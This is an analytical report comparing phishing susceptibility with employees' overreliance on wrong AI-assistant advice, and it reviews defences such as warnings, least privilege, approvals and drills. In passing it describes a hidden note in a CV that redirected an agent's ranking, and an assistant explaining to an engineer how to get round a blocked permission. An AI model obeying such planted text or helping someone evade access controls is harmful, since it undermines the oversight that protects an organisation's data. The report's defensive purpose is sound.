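There is little sign that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves as more expert gave more accurate answers before talking to the advisor but were no better at resisting it afterwards. In a study by Li and colleagues, among participants who saw only a general warning, 6.8% of IT professionals and 9.6% of other people noticed a problem. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, while 8.1% of the others did.

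Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge an agent's output but don't question how the agent produced it. One participant said "I trust the AI to get the logic right" and checked only for simple mistakes. The suggestion is plausible, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

Research on phishing is also unclear about whether expertise protects people. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) found that students with cybersecurity training were less susceptible than others, while those who knew more about phishing were more susceptible. One possible explanation is that falling for the test email taught some students about phishing before they filled in the questionnaire. Expertise may mainly protect people against errors they have met before. An engineer who has had to clean up after a folder was left public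 will probably check the next one carefully, but may be as vulnerable as anyone else to wrong advice about an unfamiliar product.

### Pressure, feedback and reviewers

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 students and staff to sort 36 emails into real and fake. Some had five minutes, while the others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. On a score where zero means guessing, the hurried group averaged 1.00 and the unhurried group 1.19. Time pressure made people somewhat worse at telling real emails from fake ones, but the unhurried group also made many mistakes.

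Shaw and Nave found no such effect on how often people followed a chatbot. But a survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain reported more careless and inappropriate use of AI (a correlation of 0.31). Strain may make people careless, but careless use could also cause strain by creating mistakes that someone has to fix.

Showing people a training page immediately after they clicked on a phishing email barely helped, but people who saw the correct answers soon learned to doubt a bad chatbot. This is probably because the chatbot's users consulted the same advisor again a few minutes later, while someone who clicks on a fake holiday policy may not see another phishing email for a month, and it will have a different story and sender. Employees use the same assistant all day, so feedback on its advice should work well if they get it.

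Engineers get immediate feedback on only some of the assistant's errors. A misspelled command fails at once, so the engineer learns that the assistant made a mistake. But a command that mistakenly makes a folder public runs successfully, and the engineer concludes that the assistant was right again. Experience therefore teaches people to watch for errors they would have noticed anyway, while the most dangerous errors can increase their trust in the assistant.

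A second person could catch such an error, but fewer people see a piece of wrong AI advice than see a phishing email. A phishing campaign may reach thousands of employees, and Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports detected campaigns quickly with little extra work for the security team. Only the insurer's engineer sees the assistant's answer. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about half of employees said they used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors, who might have objected to a wrong answer.

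### Where phishing records may mislead

Phishing tests measure how people handle messages they did not ask for. Even the best test emails, which look familiar, have to give the reader a reason to act. Li and colleagues argue that someone who delegates a task to an agent stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?" A person could be very good at judging whether an email is safe but seldom think to ask the same about an assistant's advice.

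Advice from an employer's own assistant also has two advantages that attackers have to work for, since it is usually personalised and its source usually seems credible. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested 35 phishing emails that a language model had tailored to individuals. Readers found an email less suspicious when it was more personalised (a correlation of −0.49) and when its sender seemed more credible (−0.44).

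Phishing and wrong AI advice may affect different employees. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees who used a single program, such as till staff, fell for the most phishing emails. They probably have few occasions to ask an assistant for technical advice and could do little damage by following it. A senior systems administrator may never click on a phishing email but may follow an assistant's instructions many times a day, with permission to change almost anything.

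Managers are another likely exception. At the bank that tested its staff with a restaurant discount, managers clicked less than other employees. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, managers were more likely than other employees to use AI for work and to trust it. A company that ranked its staff by phishing results would put managers and systems administrators near the bottom, and may underestimate how exposed both groups are to wrong AI advice.

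New employees are probably among the most exposed to both phishing and wrong AI advice. They click on more phishing links, and they may ask an assistant questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. But their privileges are usually limited at first, so a veteran's mistake could do much more damage.

### An untested link

No published study appears to have measured both phishing susceptibility and overreliance on AI in the same people, so a company should not assume that its phishing records predict who will act on wrong AI advice.

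The nearest thing to a test is a questionnaire that researchers have used to study both scams and misleading chatbots. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki designed it in *We will make you like our research* (2018) to measure the traits that make people go along with scams. They gave it to 6,609 people, mostly recruited through a BBC website, and asked them about ten common frauds they might have encountered. Jones and colleagues later gave the same questionnaire to participants who had talked to a misleading chatbot.

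Total scores weakly predicted both outcomes, but the traits behind the predictions differed somewhat. In the scam study, the strongest predictor of finding a fraud believable was susceptibility to social influence. Each extra point on that seven-point scale raised the odds by 37%. Poor self-control raised them by 23% and a low need for cognition by 15%. Among the chatbot's users, only need for cognition clearly mattered. A plausible reason is that con artists often use social pressure and chatbots seldom do, while a dislike of effortful thinking could make people easier to mislead in both cases. But the chatbot experiments were much smaller and could have missed modest effects of the other traits.

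Shaw and Nave adapted their questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a study by Jones, Towse and colleagues, people who scored higher on that test were somewhat better at telling phishing from real email, with a correlation of 0.26 (about 7% of the variation). The ability to doubt one's first answer may therefore protect against both phishing and wrong AI advice, though the two studies tested different people on different tasks.

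Questionnaires are unlikely to predict well which employees will act on wrong AI advice. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) note in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* that findings about who falls for phishing have conflicted, which they attribute to the lack of standard measures. In *Gotcha behavioural validation of the gullibility scale*, researchers gave 219 psychology students questionnaires and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. The students who clicked had rated themselves as more gullible. It would not be hard for a company to repeat this design and add a harmless wrong answer from its AI assistant, to test whether the questionnaires also predict who acts on wrong AI advice.

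Even if employees who click on phishing emails are more likely to follow wrong AI advice, identifying them might be of little practical use, because following wrong AI advice seems to be much more common than clicking on phishing emails. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees click on a test phishing email. If 80% of the clickers and 70% of the other employees would follow a given piece of wrong AI advice, 72 people would follow it, and a list of the clickers would miss 56 of them.

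### How often workers check AI output

Zeltser's figure of 66% comes from a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which reached over 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Its findings about work come from a subset of more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*). The survey asked employees how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. About 34% said never, 24% said rarely and 42% said sometimes or more often. The 66% therefore includes everyone who had ever done it, even those who did it rarely.

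About half of employees said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always. Habits seem to vary between countries. In Australia, 57% of employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025).

These answers are a poor measure of danger, even if they are accurate. The 66% includes both someone who once pasted in an unchecked list of synonyms and someone who makes customer files public without checking the AI's advice. Under the checking rule, leaving an answer unchecked is often sensible, so a workforce that scored zero on this question would probably be wasting a lot of time on checks.

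People may not describe their own checking accurately either. Gillespie and colleagues point out that even in an anonymous survey, respondents may underreport careless behaviour to look better. They may also sincerely believe they are more careful than they are. In a study by Li and colleagues, 75.9% of participants said before the tasks that they often checked AI output, yet only 8.6% of those who saw just the general warning noticed a problem. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had hidden the sabotage and an ordinary check would not always have exposed it.

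*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, and acting on it, which are often lumped together as "checking". One doesn't guarantee the next. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had dealt with a consistently wrong chatbot rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Most of them still took its answer to the last question, so a survey of their opinions would have understated their exposure.

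The survey's answers are hard to interpret, as the results on training show. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% vs. 40%), but they also reported more careless and inappropriate use (63% vs. 46%). Their more frequent use of AI did not fully explain the difference. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained employees may trust AI too much or feel entitled to make their own rules.

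Frequent use can expose even a careful person. An employee who takes 50 suggestions a day and checks half of them leaves 25 unchecked, while a colleague who takes five and checks none leaves five. If their suggestions were otherwise alike, the first employee would be five times as exposed, despite looking more careful in a survey. The survey is also nearly two years old, and both the models and the amount of work people give them have changed since.

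### What a month of mistakes costs

A company can compare workflows by estimating what wrong AI advice costs each of them:

Monthly loss = suggestions × error rate × share followed × share escaping review × loss each.

Suppose an AI assistant gives an IT team 2,000 minor suggestions a month, mostly small script changes, and 20 suggestions to change who can open a folder or system. Colleagues review the script changes, but no one reviews the permission changes. These numbers are invented.

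| | Minor suggestions | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions each month | 2,000 | 20 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors followed | 70% | 70% |
| Share escaping review | 10% | 100% |
| Loss from each error | 1 hour | 200 hours |
| Monthly loss | 2.8 hours | 56 hours |

The permission changes make up 1% of the suggestions and 95% of the expected loss, but the team would probably worry about the scripts. In an average month, employees follow 28 wrong minor suggestions, and colleagues catch about 25 of them, so everyone sees the assistant make mistakes. Harmful permission changes happen about once every three and a half months. Three months out of four have none, so the team could easily conclude that the assistant is especially good at permissions.

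Differences between people matter less here than differences between tasks. A team of very trusting engineers who followed 90% of wrong suggestions would lose 72 hours a month to the permission changes, while sceptics who followed half would lose 40. A reviewer who let only 10% of the errors through would reduce the original 56 hours to 5.6. But a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, would save only about eight hours.

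The formula is more reliable for ranking workflows than for predicting a particular loss. It uses the same error rate for both kinds of suggestion, although a model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure setting than about an ordinary script. At an error rate of 10%, the expected loss from the permission changes would be 280 hours a month. A model's test scores may also understate its error rate in use. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public using leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone.

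The 70% is equally uncertain. People may check a permission change more carefully than a script because more is at stake, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people check different kinds of content, so the size of any difference is unknown. Li and colleagues' results are discouraging, because participants rated the medical task the most serious of nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the problems in it.

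### Five departments

Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate AI use after accounting for how often people used AI. If the same is true of departments, their exposure will depend mainly on how much AI advice they take, what they can do with it and who reviews the result.

IT operations is probably the most exposed. More than 70% of employees in the technology industry use AI at work, compared with fewer than half in government, healthcare and transport. Administrators also have wide privileges, and their commands take effect immediately. Many teams review changes to code but not to settings, which was the weakness in the worked example. The risk is greatest when a successful command and a disastrous one produce the same message.

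Finance departments also use AI heavily, but they have long assumed that any one person might be mistaken or dishonest. As Zeltser notes, organisations already require two people to approve a wire transfer. This rule protects payments better than it protects judgements. A second approver will usually compare the amount and bank details with the invoice, but may never check whether the tax treatment was right. An approver who has doubts and asks the same assistant isn't providing an independent check. Month-end accounts should expose some errors within weeks, while a tax mistake could remain hidden until an audit. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a larger danger in financial markets, where many firms could react in the same way to one misreading and cause a sudden crash.

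In legal work, exposure to wrong AI advice depends on whether anyone is trying to prove the lawyer wrong. Opponents check the citations in a court filing, but nobody has the same reason to examine a contract clause that an AI assistant drafted badly. Both sides may sign the contract and discover the problem years later, when they disagree about what the clause means. The published court cases therefore probably draw attention to the part of legal practice where errors are most likely to be caught.

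Human resources staff may never find out that an assistant gave them bad recruitment advice. If it misreads a CV and ranks a good applicant too low, the manager interviews someone else and never learns what the company missed. One of the tasks set by Li and colleagues used a hidden note in a CV to change an agent's ranking, but an accidental misreading could have the same result. Wrong advice about leave or pay is less worrying because employees will usually complain if they get too little, though they may be slower to mention getting too much.

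Customer support staff usually have few privileges, and each answer matters little, but they send a great many. Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month and 2% are wrong. If staff send 90% of the wrong ones, half of those go uncorrected, and each uncorrected reply takes up half an hour of someone's time, the loss is 45 hours a month. That is close to the loss from the unreviewed permission changes, even without a serious incident. Much of it would fall on customers. Jake Moffatt pursued his refund, but others may pay the wrong fare or give up. Some support staff can also reset passwords, and for them a wrong answer about how to confirm a caller's identity could let a real attacker in.

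## Which defences against social engineering also work on wrong AI advice

A company can protect itself from Dana's caller by helping her recognise the fraud, or by limiting what anyone can do with her account. It can try both approaches against wrong AI advice, but helping people recognise the danger is harder because the tool that gave the advice is genuine and usually right.

### From doubt to action

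To avoid following a wrong answer, an employee normally has to doubt it, check it and act on what they find. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured whether people relied on an AI's answer, but few measured whether they had doubted it. So when a warning fails, the results seldom show which step went wrong.

To avoid the mistake, an engineer has to doubt the answer, find the error and change course, so the chance of avoiding it is the product of the probabilities of those three steps. Suppose half of all engineers doubt a wrong answer, 80% of those find the error when they check, and 90% of those change course. Then 36% avoid the mistake (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). A warning that raises the share who doubt to 60% would raise the share who avoid the mistake to 43%. If the error is so obscure that only 20% of those who check find it, the same warning would raise that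 share from 9% to about 11%.

People don't always act on their doubts. In a study by Liu and others, described by Blanchard and colleagues, 77 people did three tasks with a language model that gave them some plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most pasted whole paragraphs without first working out what the task required, and accepted some false information even after hesitating over it.

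### Warnings

The simplest defence is a line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested one in a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no significant difference to how students responded to ChatGPT's advice. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and others, a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

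Repetition may weaken such warnings further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer, and that some may take it as a sign of honesty. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the employer also undermines its disclaimer if it promotes the assistant as reliable.

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three measures in a 2025 experiment with 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. When 98% of answers are right, someone who simply rejects more of them will mostly reject good ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) judges the disclaimer more favourably,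 and notes that the other two measures often slowed people down.

Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, those people found more errors and were better at deciding when to rely on the system. The insurer could tell its engineers that the assistant often confuses the sharing settings in the new file system. But the company would first have to discover that weakness, and the warning may be wrong once the model is replaced. The 2023 result therefore supports the method but is little help in deciding what a warning should contain today.

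A system could also warn people only when an answer looks doubtful. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 technique called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is given the same question several times. Invented facts tend to vary from one answer to the next, so the system could flag them. Selective warnings cut clicks on phishing emails by about two-thirds in the experiment by Lain and colleagues, so the idea is worth testing. But the technique would probably miss an error like the one at Amazon, because a model that draws on the same outdated page each time may well repeat the same wrong answer.

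### Uncertainty, sources and explanations

One defence is for the model to say when it is unsure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". This helps only if the model sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and others found in 2025 that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought it was and how accurate it really was. Several leading models still guess about half the time when they lack the right answer, so employers can't rely on a confident tone as a sign that an answer is right.

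Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence for source citations stronger. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kim and others gave people answers with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. This is probably because a link makes an answer easier to check, which lowers *c* in the checking rule, whereas an explanation can make a wrong answer feel complete.

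Explanations of AI advice can help when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The studies used simulated advice on tasks such as mazes, where a person can check a proposed route by tracing it. An engineer would find it harder to check what an unfamiliar command does.

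Citations also carry a risk. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 decisions by 46 physicians, who worked with and without CORA, a model that cites its sources. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. At these rates, CORA would lower overall accuracy only if cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong were at least 1.8 times as common as the reverse.

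CORA therefore helped overall, but physicians who thought its citations supported an answer were more likely to accept that answer even when it was wrong. The cited source can also be wrong. If Amazon's tool had linked to the old wiki page, an engineer who opened the link would have found the same bad advice. A date and the page owner's name beside the link would have been more useful.

### Answering before seeing the advice

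Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a recommendation, usually by having them give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions in 2021 by giving people AI suggestions about nutrition, some of them wrong. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people found the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The 2021 trial predates ChatGPT and tested single suggestions, so it is more useful as background than as evidence about current assistants.

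In another trial described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three cognitive forcing methods tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they worked especially badly for people with a low need for cognition. Jones and colleagues found these people the easiest to persuade, so cognitive forcing may fail for those a company most needs to protect.

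The insurer's engineer could not have answered first, because the question was unfamiliar enough to need the assistant. But the engineer did know who was supposed to read the folder, and could have entered that on a form before the assistant replied ("two claims staff at the partner firm"), then compared it with the result. The trials did not test this version, but it relies on a judgement the employee is qualified to make.

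All these measures require attention, which may be getting scarcer. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the analytics company ActivTrak, in which time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell 9% after people adopted AI tools.

### Controls that don't depend on doubt

Security teams cannot rely on every employee to be vigilant, so they also use controls that apply to an action whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

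**Out-of-band verification.** If Dana had been required to ring the help desk on its listed number before acting on any call about her account, she would have learned that nobody there had called her, even if she hadn't doubted the caller. The engineer needs to check what the command does, not whether the assistant is genuine, since it is. Opening the shared link in a browser that isn't logged in to anything takes half a minute and doesn't rely on the assistant. If the files appear, anyone with the link can read them. The engineer should try the command on an empty folder first, because on a live folder this check would find the mistake only after the exposure had begun.

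**Two-person approval** means that a caller who talks one employee into starting a wire transfer must also deceive a second, who has not heard the story. For the folder, the best second person may be its owner in the claims department, who might not understand the command but knows that strangers shouldn't read claims. The approval request must therefore describe the effect, for example "Anyone with the link will be able to read every claims file." If it shows only a line of code, the owner has little basis for a decision and may click "yes", as most of Anthropic's testers did.

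**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access that a task needs. If Dana's account can open only the claims assigned to her, a caller who takes it over can open only those claims. Similarly, the assistant's command fails if the engineer's account cannot make folders public, however convincing the explanation was. This would have stopped the mistake more reliably than any defence that relies on judgement.

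But companies often grant more access than people need. When Amazon Web Services denied that an AI agent had caused a December outage, it blamed an engineer's role that had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Stack. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether or not the agent caused the outage. An engineer whose command is blocked may also ask an assistant how to get round the restriction, and the assistant may explain how to grant wider access, so the restriction works only if the engineer can't remove it alone.

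**Staged and reversible changes** can limit the damage from both social engineering and wrong AI advice. A bank that holds the first payment to a new account for a day gives a deceived employee time to reconsider. The engineer could similarly share one harmless file before the whole folder, and use a link that expires. Closing the folder later does not retrieve copies that strangers have made, so reversibility protects data less well than it protects a running service. This defence would have suited Amazon's case better, since a company that applies a faulty change to 1% of its shop first should break roughly 1% of it.

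**Automated checks.** Even after Dana reads out her code, a system could refuse a login from an unfamiliar device. A similar rule could refuse a public link on any folder that contains customer data. Such rules check the action itself, so a charming caller or a fluent assistant can't influence them. But they need accurate labels and will sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic's classifier is more flexible, but an earlier version sometimes wrongly classified actions as approved by the user, an error that a fixed rule against public links can't make.

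**Logs that link an action to the advice behind it.** Logs would not stop Dana or the engineer, but they can stop the next mistake. When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can search every mailbox and delete the other copies. Similarly, if the company's logs record which answer and which document led to each change, a team that discovers an outdated page can find everyone who acted on it. Without those records, the team can repair only the change that somebody reported. The logs would also contain employees' questions, including embarrassing ones, so the company should restrict who can read them.

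Several imperfect controls together can work as well as one good one. The invented IT team loses 56 hours a month to permission changes. An approver who caught half the errors would reduce that to 28 hours, and expiring links that cut the average loss from 200 hours to 40 would reduce it to about 11. Using both would reduce it to 5.6 hours, the same as a single reviewer who caught 90% of the errors.

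### Confirmation that isn't independent

That calculation assumes the controls fail for different reasons. An engineer who asks the same assistant whether its command is safe hasn't added an independent check, just as Dana wouldn't add one by ringing back on a number the caller gave her.

Checking the answer with a second assistant may not help. Suppose two assistants answer a yes-or-no question about an obscure setting, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.2%. If both take the answer from the same outdated page, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. The engineer sees two matching answers in either case and can't tell how much to trust them.

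Separately trained models can make the same errors even without a common document, as Churilov found with invented package names. A human approver can also repeat the assistant's error by asking it to summarise the request, or by consulting the wiki page the error came from. Better evidence comes from the folder's actual settings, the vendor's current manual, or a person who knows the system without looking it up.

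### Defences that check the sender

Some of the most useful defences against phishing don't protect against wrong AI advice. Sender authentication checks that an email comes from the organisation it names. Blocklists stop messages and links from known malicious sources, and many companies add a banner to email from outside. An approved assistant passes all these checks, even when its advice is wrong. Multi-factor login doesn't help either, because it only confirms the engineer's identity, which isn't in question.

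Slopsquatting is an exception because it does involve an attacker, who registers a package name that AI models have made up. A blocklist can stop a package already identified as malicious. A list of approved packages also stops those that nobody has examined yet.

### Zeltser's and OWASP's remedies

Zeltser argues that telling employees to "be careful with AI" would repeat the mistake of telling them to be suspicious of links they need for their work. Only one of his four remedies involves training, and it teaches employees a specific procedure, which is to contact security if an AI tool recommends something outside normal parameters or a way around a process. This would have helped if the assistant had told the engineer to turn off an alarm, but it probably would not have helped with the folder, because sharing by link is an ordinary suggestion.

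His second remedy would have covered the folder. It requires a human to confirm any payment, permission change or data export that an AI recommends, and the agent can't bypass this step. The rule would be stronger if it applied to these actions whether or not an AI recommended them. Otherwise an employee in a hurry could avoid the check by not mentioning the assistant.

His remaining proposals are to record what the assistant suggested and to include AI tools in security exercises. The record is the kind of log described above, and he rightly treats keeping it as a job for engineers and vendors, not employees.

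One of OWASP's two sets of remedies, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, includes a scenario with no attacker, in which a company offers a medical chatbot that gives patients poor information. Of its eight mitigations, at least three (communicating risks, labelling AI content and training users) depend largely on users doubting what the AI tells them. Another is to have models retrieve verified documents before they answer. This should reduce invented facts, but Amazon's tool went wrong by relying on a real document, so someone also has to keep the documents up to date.

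The later entry on human-agent trust, ASI09, has nine guidelines. Velida quotes them in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* and applies them to an assistant he built for his own health data. The table gives estimates of the difference each guideline would have made in the case of the insurer's folder.

| OWASP guideline | Effect on the mistaken folder change |
|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation of risky actions | Could stop it, if the request states who would gain access |
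| Tamper-proof logs | Would not stop it, but would help explain it |
| Monitoring for exposed data and risky actions | Could shorten the exposure |
| Plain-language risk summary and a way to report problems | The summary could stop it; reporting requires suspicion |
| Oversight that varies with risk | Could stop it, if the system rates public sharing as risky |
| Verifiable sources and timestamps | Would help only if the error came from an old or unofficial document |
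| Preview kept separate from effect | Could stop it, if the preview shows that anyone can open the folder |
| Visual warnings on high-risk advice | Might help until people got used to them |
| Alerts on departures from approved workflows | Would help only if the company had an approved way to share with partners |

The guideline is that the model should not write risk summaries. This is sensible because a model that has just recommended the wrong setting may describe that setting just as reassuringly in the summary.

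Velida's assistant also illustrates a limit of least privilege. All 12 of its tools are read-only, so it can't change anything by itself. But it could still report a trend in his sleep that doesn't exist, and he could change his habits in response. He considers such unintentional over-trust a bigger risk for these assistants than manipulation. Limiting an agent's access doesn't limit what a person does with its advice, so the insurer also has to limit the engineer's access.

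Practitioners may have underestimated misinformation from language models. For its 2026 list of risks in language model applications, OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Because the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh place. The incident counts are a rough guide, since risks that companies already defend against well leave fewer records. Even so, they support the approach of Steve Wilson, who founded the list. In a statement from OWASP (2026), he recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can do.

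### The review steps at Amazon

Amazon reportedly did something similar after its outages in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks to change these systems. Internal documents called this "controlled friction".

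Amazon disputes a report that it required senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents this requirement as fact and recommends it to other companies.

The broader rule that Canadian Occupational Safety describes, which covers every change to a critical system, is probably better. The incident that Amazon acknowledged involved no AI-written code, so a reviewer looking for such code might have let the change through without checking it closely. The broader rule would have applied, as long as the system was on the list.

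A senior engineer might also have known that the wiki page was out of date, but only from experience that the junior engineer and the AI tool lacked. Amazon says it has also updated its internal guidance. If that means correcting the page, the fix protects anyone with the same question, whether they ask a tool or read the page. Wharton also recommends having agents cite current sources and building in ways to undo changes, and both fit this case. The accounts of the reset were written as it began, so they can't show whether it reduced outages.

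### Drills with planted advice

A company could adapt the phishing simulation by having its AI assistant occasionally give employees a harmless wrong answer, then recording whether they follow, reject or report it. This would measure behaviour during ordinary work, which surveys can't do. Anthropic's test with planted commands was similar, but its testers were working in an artificial environment.

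A useful drill would need precautions that many phishing simulations lack. The company should choose at random who receives which error, rate in advance how hard each error is to spot, and intercept any resulting command before it takes effect. Testing each employee with one wrong answer reveals very little about that employee, so the company should use the results to compare workflows. Zeltser recommends measuring whether people report strange behaviour by an AI tool, not whether they "fell for it". Reports do seem better to reward, although an employee who quietly checks the manual and ignores the advice has also done well.

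Such drills can damage trust in a way that phishing simulations mostly avoid, because the planted answer comes from a tool that the employer has asked people to trust, while a fake phishing email imitates an outsider. By planting the error, the employer also becomes a social engineer, since it adds the intent to deceive that wrong AI advice normally lacks. Employees who discover this may reject good advice for months. They may also assume that a real error is another test and not report it.

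Even one planted error could reduce trust much more than it reduces reliability. An employee who takes 50 suggestions a day sees about 3,000 in a quarter, of which 60 are wrong at an error rate of 2%. One planted error would raise the rate to only 2.03%, but the employee might remember being tricked by their employer far better than they remember the other 60 errors.

Frequent drills would also teach employees to check the wrong things if the company planted errors in topics the assistant handles well. Planting errors the model has actually made would avoid this.

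Testing the controls seems a better place to start than testing the employees. The security team can fill a folder with invented claims, try to make it public, and see whether a rule blocks the change, whether the approver objects, and how soon anyone notices. Wharton similarly recommends simulating failures to find out how far the damage would spread. To help engineers practise spotting errors, a company can show them real mistakes from its logs in an exercise it announces beforehand. Their scores will be too high because they will be more alert than usual, but they won't have to wonder whether their employer has told the assistant to lie to them.

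### The cost of checking

The main objection to these defences is that checking uses up the time people save by using assistants. That would be true for a company that checked everything. If the assistant saves the hypothetical IT team five minutes on each of its 2,020 monthly suggestions, it saves 168 hours a month. Spending ten minutes reviewing every suggestion would take 337 hours, twice the time saved.

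Nearly all of that effort would go to suggestions that hardly matter. Reviewing the 2,000 minor ones again would take 333 hours and prevent at most 2.8 hours of losses. Reviewing the 20 permission changes would take a little over three hours, and would save as much time as it took if the reviewers caught 6% of the errors. If they caught half, they would prevent 28 hours of losses. These figures leave out the time the partner firm spends waiting for approval, which could matter more than the ten minutes each review takes.

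The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises this kind of selective checking. It recommends human review for high-impact uses such as system changes and customer advice, and warns against letting AI output trigger payments or security changes without a check. The system should decide when a check is needed, because an engineer who has just handled a hundred small requests may not notice a large one.

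Any list of high-impact actions will miss some, and managers will be tempted to add to it after every incident. Each addition gives approvers more requests and makes their job more repetitive. Someone who gets 20 requests a month sees about one each working day and can read it properly. At 2,000 a month, they would see almost a hundred a day, and most people would soon be approving requests without reading them.
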